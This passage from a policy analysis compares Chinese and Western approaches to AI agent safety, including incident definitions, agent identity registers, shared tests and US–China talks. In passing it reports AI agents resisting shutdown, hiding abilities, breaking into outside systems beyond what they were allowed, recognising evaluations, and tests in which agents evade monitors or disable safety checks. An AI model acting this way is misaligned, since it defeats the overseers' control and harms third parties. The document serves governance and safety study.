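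Standards bodies have an ordinary reason to drop such risks, since a standard needs checkable requirements and tests for deception were immature in 2024. TC260 now goes further than NIST. Framework 3.0 describes models that resisted shutdown and hid their abilities, whereas NIST mostly asks companies in its request what they know. Neither document requires anyone to test for deception.

#### Political content

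Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, judge that controlling politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules. They expected this to continue even as experts paid more attention to loss of control. Content control also affects agents, as the ideological review for government agents shows.

The nearest Western concern is manipulation. The EU code covers the use of AI to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation in 2025. An agent that runs 10,000 fake accounts to spread a rumour would worry officials in both Beijing and Brussels. But if an agent helped a journalist write an accurate article criticising the government, probably only Chinese rules would treat the article as a security problem. The two sides might also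 disagree about official agents, because the May Opinions encourage using agents for "public opinion guidance", which could count as manipulation under the EU definition if done covertly and on a large scale.

#### Supply chains and foreign dependence

Both sides worry that a tool could turn malicious after a user approves it. Anthropic considers tools on someone else's server the most dangerous because their operator can change them at any time, whereas a copy on the user's own computer stays at a version the user can inspect. CNCERT's advice to turn off automatic plugin updates follows the same reasoning.

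TC260 adds the risk that foreign governments will cut off chips, software or services. American documents omit this risk, partly because the United States is usually the supplier. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists "cementing U.S. dominance" among the programme's aims. A Chinese company that relies on American models would see that dominance as the danger TC260 describes.

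China is protecting its own position too. About two weeks before the May Opinions, Chinese authorities blocked a foreign purchase of the agent company Manus and ordered the parties to undo the deal. A commentary on the Opinions, *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes the decision as a sign that Beijing treats agents as a strategically sensitive industry. The governments differ here mainly because their market positions differ, and less because they understand agents differently.

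#### Thresholds that stop a release

The nearest Western equivalent of Shanghai AI Laboratory's red zone is the review Google DeepMind carries out before externally launching a model that has reached a relevant critical level. The company must show that it has reduced the risks to a manageable level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it also reviews large-scale internal use. Internal use matters because OpenAI's agents misbehaved in its own research environment, before customers could have used them.

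Under the EU code, a company must describe levels of risk and the safeguards for each, and estimate when its models will reach the next level. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again. This is stricter than a voluntary promise because the AI Act imposes obligations on these companies even if they don't sign the code. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could reach different decisions about similar models.

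The CAC's review of public generative AI gives Beijing unusually strong power to block a release, but the standard behind that review concentrates on what a model writes rather than what an agent does. The planned mandatory standard for agents could extend that power to cover emergency shutdown and permissions. The "circuit breakers" in TC260's framework instead stop an agent that is already running, and they come too late if people have downloaded its model.

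### Comparing like with like

| Type of document | Chinese example | Western example | Is China more concerned with security and the West with misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical list of agent risks | CNCERT's alert | OWASP's ten risks | Slightly; both stress attackers, but OWASP also names rogue agents |
| Work of a national standards body | Framework 3.0 | NIST's request | No; both cover both, and TC260 describes misbehaviour in more detail |
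| Laboratory research | Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests | The British institute's tests | No |
| Voluntary text linked to binding rules | Security standard for generative AI | EU code | Partly; the Chinese text stresses political content and the EU code includes loss of control |
| Security chief's public statement | Chen Yixin's six risks | The head of MI5's 2025 threat update | Yes |

Chinese laboratory work matches Western accounts most closely. Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven risk areas fit into the four main risks of the EU code. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and persuasion each have an equivalent there. The other four areas (deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion) all belong under loss of control, which is supposedly a concern only in the West.

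The British institute's tests of self-replication are more demanding than Shanghai's, but the researchers fear the same thing. The institute built 50 tasks that cover the separate abilities a system would need to replicate itself. In one, an agent tries to steal a model's weights while doing a legitimate job and avoiding detection by a monitoring model. The agents in Shanghai's test copied the program around the model and did not have to obtain its weights.

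The security chiefs' statements best support the common claim. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, included future autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update, according to the House of Lords Library. Almost a year later, Chen Yixin left such systems out of his six risks, although an OpenAI case had by then shown that the danger was real. The contrast is weaker for the Chinese ministry as a whole, because four days later it posted on WeChat about agents evading people's controls.

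CNCERT's publications suggest that the type of document affects which risks it mentions. Sheehan and Singer note that CNCERT released Framework 2.0 jointly with TC260 in September 2025. Framework 2.0 warned of loss of human control and proposed circuit breakers for "extreme situations". CNCERT's OpenClaw alert, issued six months later, mentioned neither. This was probably because the alert gave urgent advice to people who had just installed one program, not because CNCERT had changed its mind.

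British researchers had the reverse experience in July 2026. The AI Security Institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, it counted a total of 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet against real people or organisations. Its security team discovered this from unusual data transfers. An institute that studies misalignment thus relied on ordinary network monitoring to catch it, and the incident is hard to classify as only a security problem or only an alignment problem.

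Most of the supposed contrast over misalignment therefore comes from comparing different types of document. A smaller difference in emphasis remains. The EU code includes misalignment in one of its four main risks, while TC260 lists it alongside poorly labelled data. Western developers have also published more detailed policies on when to hold back a model. The differences over political content and foreign dependence are more robust, because these concerns appear in several types of Chinese text and have no close match in the Western ones.

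Opinion is divided within both China and the West. Anthropic thinks NIST's existing frameworks don't account for the agent itself as a source of harm. The EU code adopts the precautionary principle of acting before the evidence is complete, while NIST stresses adoption and American leadership. The experts who led the code's drafting criticised the EU for having too few staff to enforce the AI Act and supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people. In China, Zeng Yi wants outside supervision of developers, whereas Liu Zhiyuan thinks people overrate the risk of losing control. Liu's view is closer to that of many American technology executives than to Zeng's, so an expert's nationality is a poor guide to their views on agents.

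### Borrowed terms and sincere concern

A sceptic could argue that Chinese texts on loss of control repeat Western terms to make a good impression abroad, and some of the language is familiar. According to Jiang, Framework 2.0 warned that AI might copy itself, seek external power and compete with humanity for control. English-language writers had discussed those scenarios for years. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology openly presented the framework as "further aligning with international norms". In slides on agent security, Yang Qiongqian gives the international standards bodies' definition of an agent in English, then lists 系统级失控风险 ("system-level loss-of-control risk") among the challenges.

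There is also a diplomatic motive. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped write Framework 3.0, told state television that China's approach offered a practical reference for governing AI around the world, according to 央广网. He also stressed helping developing countries. TC260 publishes an official English text, so it is probably not writing only for Chinese companies.

Sheehan and Singer concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience. China released it during a national cybersecurity week, although a United Nations meeting the following week would have offered a larger foreign audience. TC260 also followed both versions with work on domestic standards. It drafted a plan for AI safety standards four months after version 1.0 and invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks ten days after version 2.0. China would have had little reason to do this work if it wanted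 only foreign approval.

The concern also has a basis in Chinese research. Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory explained version 2.0 on the CAC's website and said its core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control. His laboratory also tests models for deception and self-replication, so at least some of the people who explain official policy have colleagues who study the problem directly. However, the incidents in Framework 3.0 come from industry reports, and the clearest case involved American models. Chinese experts are therefore partly reacting to foreign evidence, which is appropriate because foreign companies have had the most serious accidents.

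The Party also has its own reason to take loss of control seriously. Sheehan and Singer write that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's. Chinese officials can sincerely fear this without sharing Western researchers' moral or philosophical views. Wang combines political and existential concerns when he describes the framework's aims as national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

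Borrowed wording is weak evidence of insincerity. Google DeepMind and the EU use nearly the same phrase for losing control of a model, and nobody would conclude that one of them is insincere. Each side's willingness to give something up for safety is better evidence. Sheehan and Singer found in 2025 that China still gave more weight to development than to risk, in both words and practice. This suggests that Chinese experts' concern is real but has limited influence over national policy. NIST's emphasis on adoption and dominance suggests that much the same is true in the United States.

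## Which shared terms could support cooperation on agent safety?

Chinese and American engineers mean the same thing by a "stolen password", but "loss of control" has several meanings within each country. Besides shared terms, cooperation requires each side to be willing to share facts. Experts from China and the West have begun to write about agents together, and in September 2026 the Chinese and American governments agreed to set up a channel for serious AI incidents, though they have not publicly defined what counts as one.

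### Texts that Chinese and Western experts share

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is the fullest joint text on agents. It came out of a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026 and drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The steering committee included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, as well as Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen. Staff of CAICT, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed, as did staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the British institute and the EU's AI Office. All took part as individuals. Nobody from CNCERT, TC260 or the American centre CAISI is listed as a contributor, though these bodies would have to put many of the ideas into practice. Concordia AI supplied a third lead writer and part of the secretariat, so it helped to shape this text too.

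The Singapore Consensus defines an agent as an AI that plans towards goals, adapts as it works through several steps and acts on its environment "with little to no human oversight". China's May policy lists five abilities and does not mention oversight. An office agent that waits for approval before every step would therefore count as an agent under the Chinese policy, but perhaps not under the Consensus.

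In the same text, loss of control means that advanced AI operates outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". People might hand over control gradually, or a system might actively undermine it. This is the strong sense of *shikong* (失控). According to a note, the definitions only explain how that document uses its terms, so a diplomat can't treat them as agreed language.

The companion report on agents has ten principles. For each, it describes rules in China, the United States, Singapore and the EU, along with what companies do. The last column lists the nearest Chinese equivalents among the texts described in earlier sections.

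| Stage | Principles | Nearest Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege, traceable identity, auditability | MIIT platform's OpenClaw advice; national standards on agent identity |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment, adversarial resilience, multi-agent stability | TC260's deployment guide and its planned standards on groups of agents |
| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility, human oversight | Planned mandatory standard; the May policy's three levels of decision |

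Interruptibility means people can stop an agent, and legibility means they can understand what it is doing. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge that some principles are much more mature than others. Groups of agents and the supply of tools and plugins are still research problems.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review backed by 29 governments. Chinese writers use it too. 全球人工智能治理趋势 ("Trends in global AI governance"), a Fudan University report by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), cites the review's finding that agents could complete software tasks that take a programmer about 30 minutes, with an 80 per cent success rate. This task length doubled every seven months, so at that rate the February 2026 figure would have more than doubled by December. The Fudan report also repeats the review's warning that people find it harder to step in before an autonomous system's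 failure does harm.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that Bengio, Yao and Russell helped convene, produced more specific language. In Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or mislead its regulators about its ability to do so. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests of self-replication and deception cover the same behaviours.

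International standards offer more technical definitions. ISO/IEC 22989, an AI vocabulary published in 2022, defines an agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve its goals. That definition is too broad for a warning system because it includes robot vacuum cleaners. The entry on controllability is more useful. It defines a system as controllable if a person or another outside agent can intervene in how it works, which fits the engineering sense of *kekong* (可控). A joint text could cite that entry to specify the term's meaning.

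Chinese companies also bring proposals to the bodies that write internet standards. In July, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) submitted *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents*, a draft with 55 measures, to the Internet Engineering Task Force. All four work for China Mobile, so the draft is a Chinese proposal rather than a shared text, and it is officially a "work in progress". It still deserves foreign engineers' attention because China Mobile is helping to write China's mandatory standard for agents, and their comments could reach the company before that standard is final.

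### The government talks of autumn 2026

The first official US–China talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. A two-year freeze followed. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) reported that the freeze was due to end after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and the two sides agreed on a new dialogue.

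In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments agreed to open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House used the terms "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council used "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The Singapore Consensus uses "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human level at any mental task, which would exclude every agent incident so far. The two governments probably mean the same thing, but a lawyer reading the texts in ten years might not realise that.

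On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement did not list these topics. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that no public document specifies who will staff the incident channel, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert.

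Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The most specific result concerned weapons. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later in the same interview that no "major military operation" should start without a person. The second version covers much less, since a drone that swerves to avoid a missile makes a military decision but does not launch a major operation. Bessent's account did not mention a session of the AI dialogue. The two leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

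In 2025 China also proposed a broader institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi promoted it again at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, but Concordia AI found the details sparse. Yao Xu and colleagues describe it as a platform mainly for developing countries, with the United Nations remaining the main channel for global rules.

The Trump administration opposes centralised control of AI by international bodies, as a White House official told the United Nations in September 2025. In Shenzhen, Trump repeated his opposition to global regulation while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But Washington has accepted a bilateral channel, and its own programme for agents relies on industry-led standards. Shared terms are therefore more likely to be adopted in a technical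 standard or a two-page bilateral note than in the charter of a new organisation.

### A common definition of an agent incident

If an agent being tested by an American company left its test environment, entered the booking system of a port in Ningbo and delayed 40 container ships, the Chinese press would probably call this *shikong* ("loss of control"). The Singapore definition would not count it as loss of control if the port's staff locked the agent out the same afternoon. An American security official might call it unauthorised access.

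"Unauthorised" is the best of these terms to build on, because someone can check what the operator allowed. Chinese officials already list unauthorised operations among the risks of agents, and NIST and OWASP use similar language. A definition for cross-border use could cover an agent's unauthorised actions on a system owned by someone outside the operator's organisation. The table applies that definition and the two meanings of loss of control to cases from earlier sections.

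| Event | Loss of control, as in Singapore | *Shikong*, weak sense | Unauthorised action on an outside system |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent misreads a request and deletes its owner's mail | No | Yes | No |
| A trading agent keeps buying until someone cuts it off | No | Yes | Only if it exceeded its authorised limits |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | No, because people stopped them | Yes | Yes |
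| An OpenAI agent enters closed parts of an Australian health statistics portal | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent works out salaries from files it may read | No | Arguably | No |

The definition misses harm that an agent does within its permissions, as in the salary case. This gap is serious for a company but less so for two governments, because such harm usually stays inside one organisation. The definition also needs a threshold, because officials would soon ignore a channel that reported every harmless intrusion. OpenAI, for example, found no evidence that its agent had reached any patient's records in Australia. A sensible starting threshold would cover disruption to hospitals, ports, banks or power supplies, and any agent that its operator cannot stop.

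A report of the Ningbo incident would need to give the time, the affected system, what the operator had authorised, what the agent did and whether it had stopped, but not the model's weights or the company's prompts. Even a report this limited could be used as propaganda, as the Global Times showed with its "rescue" headline in July. China's scale for AI incidents also covers harmful content, so Beijing could try to report an essay critical of the Chinese government because it was written with an American chatbot. The definition of an incident should therefore exclude cases where the only complaint is about what a system wrote.

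The two governments could test a definition before using it. Each would give its analysts the same 20 past cases and ask whether each case required a warning under the definition. If both teams guessed at random, they would agree on about ten. Agreement on 18 would show that the definition works, and the two disagreements would show which words need changing.

### Agent identity across borders

The technical terms match best here. Engineers in both countries mean much the same by a key, a signature or a certificate, and traceable identity is one of the companion report's ten principles. The difficulty is deciding whose register to trust. In a legitimate version of the Ningbo case, a shipping company's agent in Seattle books a berth:

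1. The agent signs its request with a secret key and attaches a certificate from an American register.
2. The port's system checks the signature and confirms that it accepts certificates from that register.
3. It checks that the register has not cancelled the identity.
4. It applies the port's own limits on what a foreign agent may do.

The third step matters most for safety. If somebody hijacks the Seattle agent, the register can cancel its identity, but this helps only if the cancellation reaches the port before the agent makes its next booking. Software would also have to support more than one signature method, because Chinese systems often use China's own algorithms.

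The registers would exchange their public keys, lists of cancelled identities and the name of the organisation behind each agent, but would not need to exchange the names of individual users. Han and colleagues want logs to record a user identifier and the time to the millisecond, which is reasonable inside one company. Records shared across a border could instead carry a code that only the home register can match to a name.

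A government could misuse a register to watch trade. If the port queried the American register about every agent, the register's operator would learn which companies were doing business in Ningbo. The port can avoid this by downloading the whole list of cancelled identities and checking it locally. A government could also order its register to cancel a rival country's agents during a trade dispute. This problem is harder because no signature method prevents it, so a port would need a way to handle bookings when a register's operator stops cooperating.

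Identity certificates would have done little to stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because a trespassing agent has no reason to show one. Casper and Mindermann also describe agents that earn cryptocurrency to pay their own running costs, which might have no organisation to name. A service can still give unidentified agents less access. To test the system, each side could cancel some test identities and count how many foreign services still accepted them an hour later. It could also pick 100 recorded actions and check how many it can trace through the registers to a responsible company.

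### Shared tests for loss of control

Researchers can settle a disagreement about a term by replacing it with a test, such as counting how often a model interferes with a shutdown script. The Singapore Consensus lists shutdown resistance and autonomous replication among the early signs to measure. Concordia AI reported in 2024 that China supported joint AI risk assessments in principle.

The same test can still produce very different numbers. CAICT reported that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 trials, while Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan reported 79 per cent. The Fudan figure comes from trials in which nobody explicitly told the model to cooperate, and that instruction probably explains most of the gap. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since a true rate of 7 per cent would usually produce between about 2 and 12 cases of resistance in 100 trials. An official who saw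 only one of the figures could conclude either that o3 rarely resists shutdown or that it usually does.

Laboratories therefore need to exchange test conditions along with scores. Casper and Mindermann want evaluators to record the version of the system, its environment and tools, the wording of the task, how hard the testers pushed the model and what counted as success. Laboratories can share most of this information without revealing secrets.

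Han and colleagues define each measure as a pass rate, the share of test cases passed, and count a late response as a failure. In the shutdown test, evaluators send a stop command and check whether any process is still running. In another test, they let an agent rewrite its own prompts and code 100 times, then check whether it has disabled safety monitoring. The second test is much better suited to testing for loss of control because it gives the agent a chance to remove its own limits.

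A developer that knows a test's questions can train a model to pass it, and a test of whether an agent can escape from a sandbox may contain a working method of escape. The two sides could therefore publish their testing methods but keep the test cases private. For more sensitive models, the Consensus suggests arrangements that hide the model's parameters from the evaluator and the exact tests from the developer.

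No sharing arrangement solves the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. After examining a Claude model that often remarked that it was being tested, Apollo Research concluded that its evaluation could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. If Beijing and Washington relied on the same test and a model recognised it, both would misjudge the model, so some differences between national tests are worth keeping.

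An open-weight model would be a good place to start, because a laboratory in Shanghai and one in London can download identical copies without sharing secrets. If both run the agreed procedure 500 times and get similar rates, the procedure works. If the rates differ, they can compare logs to find out why.

### Warnings between national response teams

Incident response teams have cooperated the longest. CNCERT has belonged to FIRST, the global association of such teams, for more than 20 years, and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, is also a member. The teams share numbered lists of software flaws and severity scales. These terms describe a flaw in OpenClaw well, but they don't cover an agent that broke out of a test on its own.

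If an agent were inside the Ningbo port's computers, CNCERT would need to know which network addresses it was using, which passwords it might have and, above all, who could switch it off. A named engineer who answers the phone at any hour would be more useful than a careful description of misalignment.

The July break-in suggests that the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Even with a fast line to Beijing, OpenAI could not have warned anybody until it recognised the agents as its own, but Hugging Face could see that something was attacking it. If the victim had been Chinese, CNCERT could have sent the addresses to Washington and asked whether an American laboratory was running agents from them. American officials would then need a quick way to ask the laboratories, which depends on domestic rules rather than diplomacy.

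Asking such a question might also prevent retaliation. Christopher LaRoche, whom EconoTimes quotes from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a government that had ordered an attack could claim that an agent acted on its own, much as governments already blame independent hackers. The side receiving that claim should therefore judge it by whether the attack stops within hours and whether the operator hands over logs.

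Details of an unpatched flaw are the most dangerous information to share. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report newly found flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, and foreign analysts fear that Chinese intelligence services see these reports before a fix is ready. American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own use. An early warning can give only the agent's network addresses and the signs of its presence, without explaining how it got in. The software's maker should receive that explanation so it can fix the flaw.

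Two drills a year, held on unannounced days with harmless test agents, would show whether the channel works. The teams would record how long it took to get a reply from someone who could stop the agent. Australia did not hear about the June intrusion until 10 September, so a reply within a day would be a large improvement.

### Different aims, secrets and mistrust

Sceptics can cite the Geneva talks as proof that two governments can accept the same agenda and want different things from it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that past efforts turned into airings of grievances. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, argue that talks should begin by building a common understanding rather than negotiating outcomes. That is a modest aim, but drills and shared case lists can show fairly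 quickly whether the two sides understand each other. They also work between governments with different motives, since both would want to know whose agent was in their port, even though Beijing may fear disorder and Washington may fear losing its lead.

The risk of leaking offensive knowledge arises mainly with shared tests and warnings about flaws. Casper and Mindermann compare safety research to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete but share safety information. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a report on how an agent broke into a bank may help someone rob it, unlike a report on a faulty rudder, which doesn't help anyone attack an aircraft. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also in EconoTimes, more cautiously proposes starting with limited technical information that reveals no sensitive details.

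Export controls can block cooperation. China may ask for chips in return for safety commitments, a trade the Carnegie Endowment opposes. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, goes further and argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, so Washington should combine narrow talks with maximum pressure on exports. Kimmel notes that Chinese state media already accuse the United States of confusing AI safety with a blockade, and more pressure would strengthen that suspicion. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the leaders still announced an agreement on military AI. Pressure therefore does not rule out a narrow deal, although one case can't show that it helps.

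The controls could also apply to the safety tools. A shared test that finds software flaws might need a licence under China's October draft. The draft exempts technology that is already public, so publishing the test would avoid most of this problem, but that would not work for the private test cases.

Mistrust of state agencies is harder to answer because much of it is justified. The CAC censors speech, and both the Ministry of State Security and American intelligence agencies spy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) also identifies a practical obstacle: neither government has a body with both the skill to test models and authority over national security. The paper predicts that, without such a body, an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

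Informal talks avoid some of this mistrust. In Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (2026), Edelman described seven years of unofficial meetings on AI and national security, which continued while relations between the governments got worse. Yao Xu and colleagues also value such talks as a way to ease tension, and recommend starting with evaluation tools and technical interfaces because these are less politically sensitive. Singapore has already brought both sides together, so it could host the test cases and referee the drills. But academics and Singaporean officials can't order an American or Chinese company to stop an agent, so the incident channel will eventually need an official in each government who can.
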